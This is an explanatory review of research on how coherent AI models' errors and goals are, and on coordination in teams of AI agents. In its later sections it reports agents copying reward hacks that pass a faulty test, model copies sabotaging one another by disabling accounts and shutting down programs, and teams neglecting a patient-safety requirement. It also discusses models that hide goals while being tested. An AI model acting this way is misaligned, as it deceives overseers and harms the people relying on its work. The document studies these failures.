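This comparison controls for a question's difficulty but not for its other properties. One critic pointed out that a short argument may lead plausibly to only one or two of the options, while a longer one can lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of how the question is built, whatever model answered it. The cause could also run in the other direction, with a model reasoning for longer because it has not settled on an answer.

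Another result suggests that longer reasoning doesn't itself make errors more random. Developers let users set a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. A long attempt by a model that usually answers quickly may instead be a sign that something has gone wrong.

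More mistakes don't automatically mean more error-incoherence, as the code example shows. A model that fails a test 90 percent of the time is more consistent than one that fails it 30 percent of the time. So the rise in error-incoherence with length can't be dismissed as the trivial result of harder tasks causing more random mistakes. It is a real finding about how these models fail, even if its cause is unclear.

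### Model size

To study the effect of model size, the researchers grouped the general knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Error-incoherence rose on hard questions because larger models reduced bias more than variance, not because their answers became more erratic. For example, if a larger model cuts bias² from 0.20 to 0.10 and variance from 0.20 to 0.15, both improve, but error-incoherence rises from 50 to 60 percent.

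Hägele and colleagues repeated the test with two other model families. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not show it on the general knowledge test. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. Critics thought the first version overstated the effect of size, and in a revised summary the researchers call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

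### A model trained to imitate an optimiser

Model size had its clearest effect in the toy optimiser experiment. Hägele and colleagues took a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions, 50 times more sharply curved in one direction than in another, and used a simple program to descend it in small steps from 20,000 random starting points. They trained small language models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict each step from the current position, then let each model take 2,048 steps on its own.

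Larger models ended closer to the bottom, but as models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. The researchers concluded that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The toy models' variance must come from their different starting points, because they always chose the most probable next symbol and so would take the same path each time from the same point. The variance on the other tasks has a different source. The small models' bias came from losing the path and stalling, which is better described as a lack of skill than as the pursuit of another goal. Stalling also reduced their variance, which made them look more coherent.

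### Averaging several attempts

If errors vary at random, averaging E attempts should, in theory, divide the variance by E and leave the bias unchanged. Model B in the earlier example has a bias² of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08. Averaging four of its attempts reduces the variance to 0.02 and error-incoherence from 80 to 50 percent. With 32 attempts, the variance is 0.0025 and error-incoherence is 11 percent.

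Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected, variance fell as 1/E, where E is the number of answers averaged. The method works less well for a model that acts in the world, because it can't repeat an action such as sending an email and average the results. The researchers expect other ways of correcting errors to have a similar effect. They suggest that larger reasoning budgets may help by giving a model more chances to notice a mistake and go back.

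### Does the ratio say anything about goals?

Hägele and colleagues ask whether a future AI is more likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently or to fail in ways that serve no goal. They treat bias as a sign of the first and variance as a sign of the second, and the strongest objections are to this step.

Bias need not come from a goal. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has a consistent false belief, not a hidden goal. A model that answers "B" to every question has an error-incoherence of zero. Varied behaviour can also serve a stable goal. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses moves at random because opponents can exploit predictable ones.

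The ratio also does not measure total error. Critics asked why a very powerful model with a tiny bias and a somewhat larger, but still tiny, variance should reassure anyone. One of the researchers replied that this would still be better, since a model that pursued an unintended goal would be less likely to pursue the same one in every copy and at every moment. He added that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but do not specifically target the balance of bias and variance in what remains, so that balance is an open question however capable models become.

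The two sides also disagreed about deception. The researcher argued that a model with a secret goal fits the framework, because it would consistently produce an outcome its developers did not want. But a model that hides its goal during testing would answer correctly, and its few errors could be entirely random. Low bias on a test is therefore weak evidence about what a model would do when it no longer expects to be tested.

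A more modest defence of the work also came up in the discussion. Some researchers expect training to produce systems that are very good at achieving goals before it gives them the right goals. Such a system should usually fail in the same way each time, because it competently pursues a consistent goal. If failures vary instead, that counts slightly against this expectation. This seems fair, provided the evidence is treated as only slight.

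Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known right answer, so it reveals little about open-ended goals or hidden objectives, and that it doesn't address training that rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a company trains a customer service model by rewarding it for every case it closes. A more capable model may close cases more reliably without solving anyone's problem, so its errors, measured against what the company wanted, would become more consistent as its capability grew. The researchers believe their tasks were largely free of this problem, but they worry that it could account for most of the error in very capable models, so they recommend more work on badly chosen rewards. They now consider failures that resemble industrial accidents more likely than before, such as an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

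### Repeated trials on models from late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 much newer models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. The researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so the error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions.

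The published figures do not include error-incoherence, but they allow a rough estimate of it. If a model always failed the same questions, four attempts in a row would all fail as often as a single attempt. If its failures were spread randomly over all the questions, four in a row would be rare, at about 1 percent for the weakest model, which fails 31.3 percent of single attempts. The fourth column divides the rate of four failures in a row by the rate of single failures.

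| Model | One attempt fails | Four attempts all fail | Ratio | All four variants right, four times each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 95% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.7% | 1.6% | 59% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.2% | 2.1% | 66% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% | 71% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.4% | 10.6% | 65% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2% | 14.6% | 58% | 25.6% |
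| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 16.4% | 52% | 18.6% |

For 17 of the 18 models, the ratio lies between 52 and 71 percent, with no clear trend, although the weakest of them fails more than ten times as often as the strongest. The exception is the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Nearly all of its failures are on questions that it gets wrong every time. When answers count only as right or wrong, bias² is the chance that two attempts both fail, which cannot be lower than the chance that four do. Error-incoherence is therefore at most about 5 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and at most 29 to 48 percent for the others. Astra's figure is fragile because it depends on about a dozen questions.

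Better models therefore do not have more random failures on easy tasks. This is not a true replication, because the tasks and scoring differ and most developers do not publish the sizes of their models. It also does not cover hard questions, where Hägele and colleagues found the opposite trend.

Both studies found that models did better with more reasoning effort. Kelly and colleagues found that it raised the share of groups that Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered perfectly from 35.3 to 67.6 percent. The benefit was small on tasks that depended on seeing a picture correctly. When effort was reduced from high to low, Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on visual ones.

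Comparing variants reveals inconsistency that repeated attempts at a single question would miss. In one group of spatial reasoning variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, in 78 of 108 attempts. The models failed the other three variants in only 11 of 324 attempts, although the researchers had checked that all four required the same reasoning. More generally, a model that failed one variant was only slightly more likely to fail the others. A failure can therefore recur on nearly every attempt, and count as bias, yet disappear when a small detail of the task changes.

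### Preferences between outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues studied goals more directly, by asking models to choose between possible outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed many pairs of these to 18 models with downloadable weights and five proprietary ones. For each pair, the model had to say which outcome it preferred by answering only "A" or "B".

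The researchers asked about each pair of outcomes in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always answers "A" therefore counts as indifferent between the two, although one could also call it inconsistent. More capable models expressed clearer preferences, perhaps partly because the order of the options influenced them less.

More capable models also had fewer circular preferences. If a model chose at random within every pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle. In the largest models, the share was below 1 percent.

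The researchers then tested whether a single scale could explain all of a model's choices. They gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², because a model may value the same outcome differently from one answer to the next. The chance that it prefers x to y is then

Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose three outcomes have average values of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should prefer the first to the second 84 percent of the time, and the second to the third equally often. It should prefer the first to the third 98 percent of the time. The researchers fitted the values to some of a model's choices and used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models.

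Larger models were also more consistent in choosing between gambles, coming closer to valuing an even chance of two outcomes halfway between the values of the two, as a model that follows a single scale should. The scale also predicted some answers outside the two-option format. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60 percent of the time.

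Unlike error-incoherence, these results are about goals, but they may make models look more consistent than they are. Many of the outcomes are very different, which makes it easier to choose between them consistently. Some of the decoy experiments on monkeys had the same weakness. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar found that consistency did not improve with model size when they varied the options, which also suggests that the results overstate consistency. The results also measure stated preferences rather than actions, and even the largest models often named something other than their highest-valued option in the open questions.

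Consistent preferences at one moment need not lead to consistent behaviour over time. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between 1,000 dollars now and various amounts delayed by up to five years. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which also describes many people's choices. On this curve, an amount A received after t months has a present value of A/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience.

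Suppose k is 0.1, and a model can have 1,000 dollars on a certain date or 1,500 six months later. Two years before that date, the larger amount is worth 375 dollars to the model and the smaller one 294, so it plans to wait for the larger amount. When the date arrives, the larger amount is worth about 938 dollars and the smaller one 1,000, so it takes the smaller amount instead. Hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better, but the researchers left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve, and they did not test for such reversals. If models acted on these stated preferences, larger ones could rank outcomes more consistently and still fail to keep to a plan.

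The main results of the two studies do not conflict, because a model can have stable preferences and variable errors at the same time, and both may increase with size. For example, a model may always prefer a cure for a disease to a pet parrot and still give a different answer each time it is asked a hard chemistry question.

### Long tasks and drifting goals

Goal drift is an agent's gradual move away from its assigned goal during a long task. An agent asked to cut a company's energy bill might start by collecting the bills in a spreadsheet, and a hundred steps later be working mainly on the spreadsheet's layout. Detecting this requires checking what the agent is working towards at several points within one attempt.

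Hägele and colleagues compared how separate attempts ended, which does not directly measure whether an agent drifted from its goal. Drift towards the same distraction each time would count as bias, and drift towards different ones would count as variance. Their coding tasks allowed up to 250 messages, and attempts with more actions ended less predictably. But most failed attempts at fixing software probably come from wrong ideas about the fault rather than a change of goal. In the toy optimiser, error-incoherence rose as a model took more steps, but those models had only one destination and no competing goals to drift towards.

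Longer tasks might change the results in either direction, because they give an agent more time both to lose track of the task and to notice that it has. Developers also train newer models specifically to complete long tasks, so a trend in models from 2025 may not continue.

### Habits that stay in one context

A model can also act on different goals in different settings while behaving consistently in each one. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that when Anthropic uses alignment training to shape the character of its Claude models, the training often changes their behaviour only in narrow contexts. This resembles the imaginary model that learned to express uncertainty about medicine but not about programming. Asking that model a medical question thirty times would not reveal the problem, because it would express uncertainty every time.

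Some alignment training carries over better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer test conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large as the original. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, produced less effective methods.

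The two reports are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing tests already measure well, whereas a character has to appear in situations that nobody listed in advance. Their methods also work on larger models, but this does not show that a habit learned in one setting spreads to others within the same model. Lindsey does not report that the problem gets worse with size, so that report is evidence that current models lack some goal coherence, but not that growth reduces it.

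### Is there a brain-like cause?

Large brains have to coordinate more parts over longer distances. If a similar problem made AI models inconsistent, larger models' errors should be more incoherent than smaller models' errors at the same reasoning length. Hägele and colleagues' Qwen3 results on science questions count against this, because error-incoherence rose with reasoning length almost identically in models of every size. Signal delay is an even less likely cause, since the chips that run a model normally wait for each other's results.

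The researchers suggest two mechanisms but tested neither. One is that small random variations accumulate over a long series of steps unless something corrects them. This is plausible, but accumulation alone would not produce their result, because consistent errors also accumulate, and they do so faster. Suppose each step adds a random error with a variance of 1 and a steady push of 0.1 in one direction. After 100 steps, the variance is 100 and the bias is 10, so bias² is also 100 and error-incoherence is 50 percent. After 1,000 steps, the variance is 1,000 but bias² is 10,000, and error-incoherence has fallen to 9 percent. For error-incoherence to rise with the number of steps, a model would have to correct its steady errors better than its random ones, or its later steps would have to magnify early differences. A model might, for example, pick one of two approaches to a proof almost at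 random and then build on that choice for 50 steps.

The second suggestion is that language models are dynamical systems, in which each state leads to the next according to some rule. Very few of the possible rules make a system move steadily towards one goal, and Hägele and colleagues argue that the number of constraints needed often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the system can vary. Critics replied that very few possible rules produce grammatical English either, yet training produces them. One of the researchers agreed that almost every useful property is rare in this way and takes work to achieve. The argument is therefore a reason to expect that consistency requires training, but not that training will fail in larger models.

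The closest parallel with animals is the need for correction. An elephant can't adjust a pre-planned movement partway through, and a model that never checks its earlier steps has a similar problem. The researchers looked for signs of checking by counting how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" in their reasoning. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on science questions, but on general knowledge questions, models that wrote it more often had more incoherent errors, perhaps because they were reconsidering answers that were already right. Written reasoning may also become a poorer guide to what a model is doing. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

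One kind of error in the newer models looks like a failure of integration. Kelly and colleagues used another AI model to classify wrong answers, and it identified 132 cases in which a model slipped while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. But 111 of the 132 slips came from the smallest and fastest models. If growth made a model's parts harder to coordinate, one would expect more of the slips to come from larger models.

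## Coordination in systems of many AI agents

Developers increasingly run AI models in teams of agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop of acting, reading the result and deciding what to do next. A team of agents resembles a large brain with thin long-distance links more closely than a single model does. Each agent has its own context, the text it has read and written so far, which the others can't see. It does most of its work internally and sends short messages, which the others may not read right away. In one system, eight agents processed about 20 million tokens on a typical research question, or about 2.5 million each, but the main content of a message could be at most 1,024 tokens long. Unlike the chips that run a single model, agents often act without waiting for messages still on their way.

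### Counting the channels

If every agent can message every other, n agents have n(n − 1)/2 channels. Ten agents have 45 channels and 100 agents have 4,950, so a team ten times as large has 110 times as many. This is the problem Ringo described for neurons, except that extra channels give agents more to read instead of taking up space. If 100 agents each send everyone else a 500-token update, every agent has to read 49,500 tokens, and the team reads almost 5 million in total.

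A hub reduces the number of links to n − 1, or 99 for a team of 100. The other agents then read only what the hub sends them, but the hub still has to read 49,500 tokens, and the whole team depends on it.

In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured problems with two ways of coordinating agents. When all agents read each other's work, going from two agents to sixteen raised token use per web research question from 5.6 million to 48.5 million, while accuracy stayed between 28 and 32 percent. A system with a hub lost more than half its score when each agent, including the hub, randomly missed a fifth of its steps.

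Their own system replaces messages with a shared record. Agents publish short findings in a searchable store. Each search returns a limited number of findings, ranked partly by how often other agents have cited them, so the amount an agent reads per search doesn't grow with the team. Accuracy on the web research questions rose from 38 percent with one agent to 65 percent with sixteen. The score on a task of finding contradictions in software manuals rose with every doubling up to 128 agents, the largest team tested. The score on mathematical proofs hardly improved beyond 16 agents.

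Only part of this gain comes from sharing notes. Four agents working independently answered 38 percent of the web research questions correctly. Giving each agent a private store of notes raised this to 47 percent, and letting them read each other's notes raised it to 55 percent.

### When a team beats one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The current version covers 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with nine models and six sets of tasks. Teams in the main comparison had up to four agents. A team had the same limit on total reasoning tokens as a single agent, so any tokens it used for coordination were unavailable for the task.

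| Arrangement | Turns per task | Success, all tasks | Success, financial research | Success, Minecraft crafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 47% | 35% | 57% |
| Independent agents, answers joined at the end | 11.4 | 37% | about 55% | 17% |
| Hub that directs the others | 27.7 | 46% | 63% | 28% |
| Every agent messages every other | 26.1 | 48% | 61% | 33% |
| Hub plus some direct messages | 44.3 | 45% | 60% | 35% |

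Teams did much better at financial research because the work divides naturally. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting an object in the game Minecraft, by contrast, is a short series of steps, each dependent on the one before. In one example, a team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to do the crafting, although only the third job needed an agent of its own.

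The teams took between 58 and 515 percent more turns than a single agent. With about 4,800 tokens per task, a single agent could use about 670 tokens per turn, while the team with a hub and direct messages could use about 110. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, so doubling the size of a team more than triples its turns. By their formula, ten agents would need 157 turns, leaving about 30 tokens per turn. This figure is extrapolated from small teams, and it assumes a fixed budget, which is a severe constraint. The larger teams of Qi and colleagues used more computation in total.

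The paper reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for a team with a hub. These figures are estimates, made from records of the runs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of the increase in wrong answers. By the average success rates in the table, teams with a hub failed about as often as a single agent, and independent agents about 1.2 times as often.

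Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents rarely helped once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of the tasks. In one exception, a single agent succeeded on 63 percent of a set of office tasks, and a team whose agents all exchanged messages with one another succeeded on 66 percent. *PACE* (2026) adds that gains necessarily shrink as scores approach 100 percent, and that the high and low single-agent scores came from different sets of tasks, so the threshold may reflect differences between the tasks. In the published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal principle.

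Other studies also find that adding agents eventually stops helping, though some of the evidence is thin. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one model's score in abstract algebra rose from 61 percent with two agents to 73 percent with four, then fell to 65 percent with eight. Those percentages are consistent with a 51-question test, on which the fall would be only four questions. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the best team size for building web applications at about eight, but that figure is based on tokens used per agent.

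The limit also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. With two older models, the share of proposed changes that made it into the game fell steeply as the team grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly because each agent kept to its own files, so most work stayed local, as it does in larger brains. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high share of accepted changes with a lot of work on shared files, though its games, like all the others, were bad.

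### Diffusion of responsibility

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of AI agents served business goals better than single agents did, but followed ethical requirements less well, across 12 tasks in consulting and software. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*. Sohl-Dickstein, whose essay proposed that more intelligent systems are less coherent, worked on both studies.

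In their main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars and discharging one cost 500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and cost no more than 1,000 dollars per patient on average. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the budget covered treatment for only 14. Even a perfect program would miss half the cases if it stayed within budget, and catching 27 cases, the minimum needed to reach 95 percent, would cost at least 1,445 dollars per patient.

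The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. The manager divided the program into eight parts, and the programmers did not communicate directly with one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The gap did not grow with capability on every task. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

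Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix the program. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher among runs that matched on whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

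This analysis is suggestive, but the AI model that labelled the agents' behaviour was told how each run had turned out. This may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. The same three behaviours also explained the gap in the news task much less well.

The attempted remedies are more direct evidence, because the researchers changed the team and measured the result. Group chats, several forms of mutual review, and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. It brought teams back to about the level of a single agent in the sepsis task and close to it in most of the news tests. The study covered only Claude models.

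### One agent for everyone or one each

The agents in those teams all had the same instructions. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead studied agents that work for different people and share a scarce resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared a single agent serving everyone with a team of agents that each served one person and could exchange messages. The table gives the results for two models in three of the settings.

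| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one shared agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: value of fixes included before the deadline, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Full clinic: urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

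In the fourth setting, groups of people ordered food or booked a trip together, and one of them made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

Many of the failures in the fourth setting were failures of integration, in which information arrived too late to use. In 94 to 99 percent of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that completed it. That agent had the message in its context in only 47 to 67 percent of runs. When the researchers repeated failed runs with Opus 5, 45.5 percent succeeded without any change, and 73.1 percent succeeded when the software blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages.

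Better communication would not have prevented every failure. In 57 percent of the cases where Opus 5 agents failed to book an urgent patient whose details had arrived in several separate calls, the agent handling the case already had all the relevant facts. Opus 5 teams did better at the clinic when the agents could not message each other, succeeding with 81.0 percent of patients instead of 69.5 percent. Without messaging, the agents still shared a calendar and patient notes, much as the hemispheres of a split-brain patient share a body and surroundings.

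Larger teams also contained more agents that did nothing. In the budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. The average number of active agents per team also fell, from between two and three to fewer than two. The larger teams worked on different scenarios, so size may not be the only cause. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved results at every size. With instructions to rank jobs by value, teams with a lead outperformed the single shared agent for four and eight users, but not for sixteen.

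Each agent may have served its own user consistently while the group did badly, so these results do not show that any agent had incoherent goals.

### How cheating spreads

A group can also fail because its members copy each other too readily. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to pass a test and allowed them to stop and report the problem. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna.

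Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. Vaid showed agents the same cheat and varied only the information about it in the record. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who saw them in the record still cheated. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass the test.

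To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. The record did not mark any code as accepted. Cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 percent.

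The network result comes from one programming problem, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the only other problem Vaid tried in the networks. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Team size alone did not cause the cheating, since almost no agents cheated in teams of 7 or 256 when the shared record was empty.

### Losing the goal or sharing the wrong one

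The sepsis teams and Vaid's networks failed in opposite ways. In the sepsis teams, each agent did its own part, but the team as a whole did not pursue its assigned safety goal. In Vaid's networks, the agents acted more and more alike, but they were working towards passing a faulty test. A group like this can be highly coherent, so its failure is closer to the original worry about advanced AI than to a hot mess.

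Separate agents that miss each other's messages need to share more, but agents that copy each other's cheats would have done better seeing less of each other's work, like the ant scouts that know only one nest.

Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36 percent of the time. As often happens in human groups, agents either did not mention facts that only they knew or did not press them once the others seemed to agree.

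Agents that run the same model are more alike than any two animals, because their weights are identical. When Anthropic started 30 copies of one model on the same project, 18 independently chose the same name for their first branch of the code. This similarity can be a handicap when a group's members need to do different things. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could finish all their jobs only if at least six chose one resource and at least two chose another. Giving each agent its own random number hardly changed how often one model's agents chose the first resource overall, but it led agents in the same group to choose differently, and nine of the 24 groups then finished every job.

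Agents with identical weights can have different goals, because an agent's goal also depends on its context. Anthropic told three copies of one model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies soon began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts and repeatedly shutting down each other's programs. The outcome again depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, whereas in most runs with the two oldest models, the conflict ended by force or did not end.

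### What agents can do that brain regions cannot

Unlike a brain region, an AI agent can usually attempt the whole task alone. If a team of agents coordinates badly, the developer can therefore often go back to one agent, or use a team only for work that divides easily. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that two coding agents sharing a job did worse than one working alone.

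Developers can also copy agents exactly. A copy starts with all the skills of the original, so a team can grow without training new agents, but each copy also has the same weaknesses.

Unlike a brain region, an AI agent can be cleared and restarted with only its notes. This can remove a bad habit if the habit is in the agent's context and not in its weights. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those whose record had been empty. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated.

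The most important difference is that AI agents can share a searchable record of what all of them have worked out, which brain regions lack. Such a record let Qi and colleagues' teams grow to 128 agents without overloading any agent, but a shared record was also how cheating spread in Vaid's teams. Qi and colleagues rank findings by how often other agents build on them, which helps true and useful ones stand out. If agents found a cheat useful, the same ranking might bring it to the top of everyone's search results, though Qi and colleagues did not test this.
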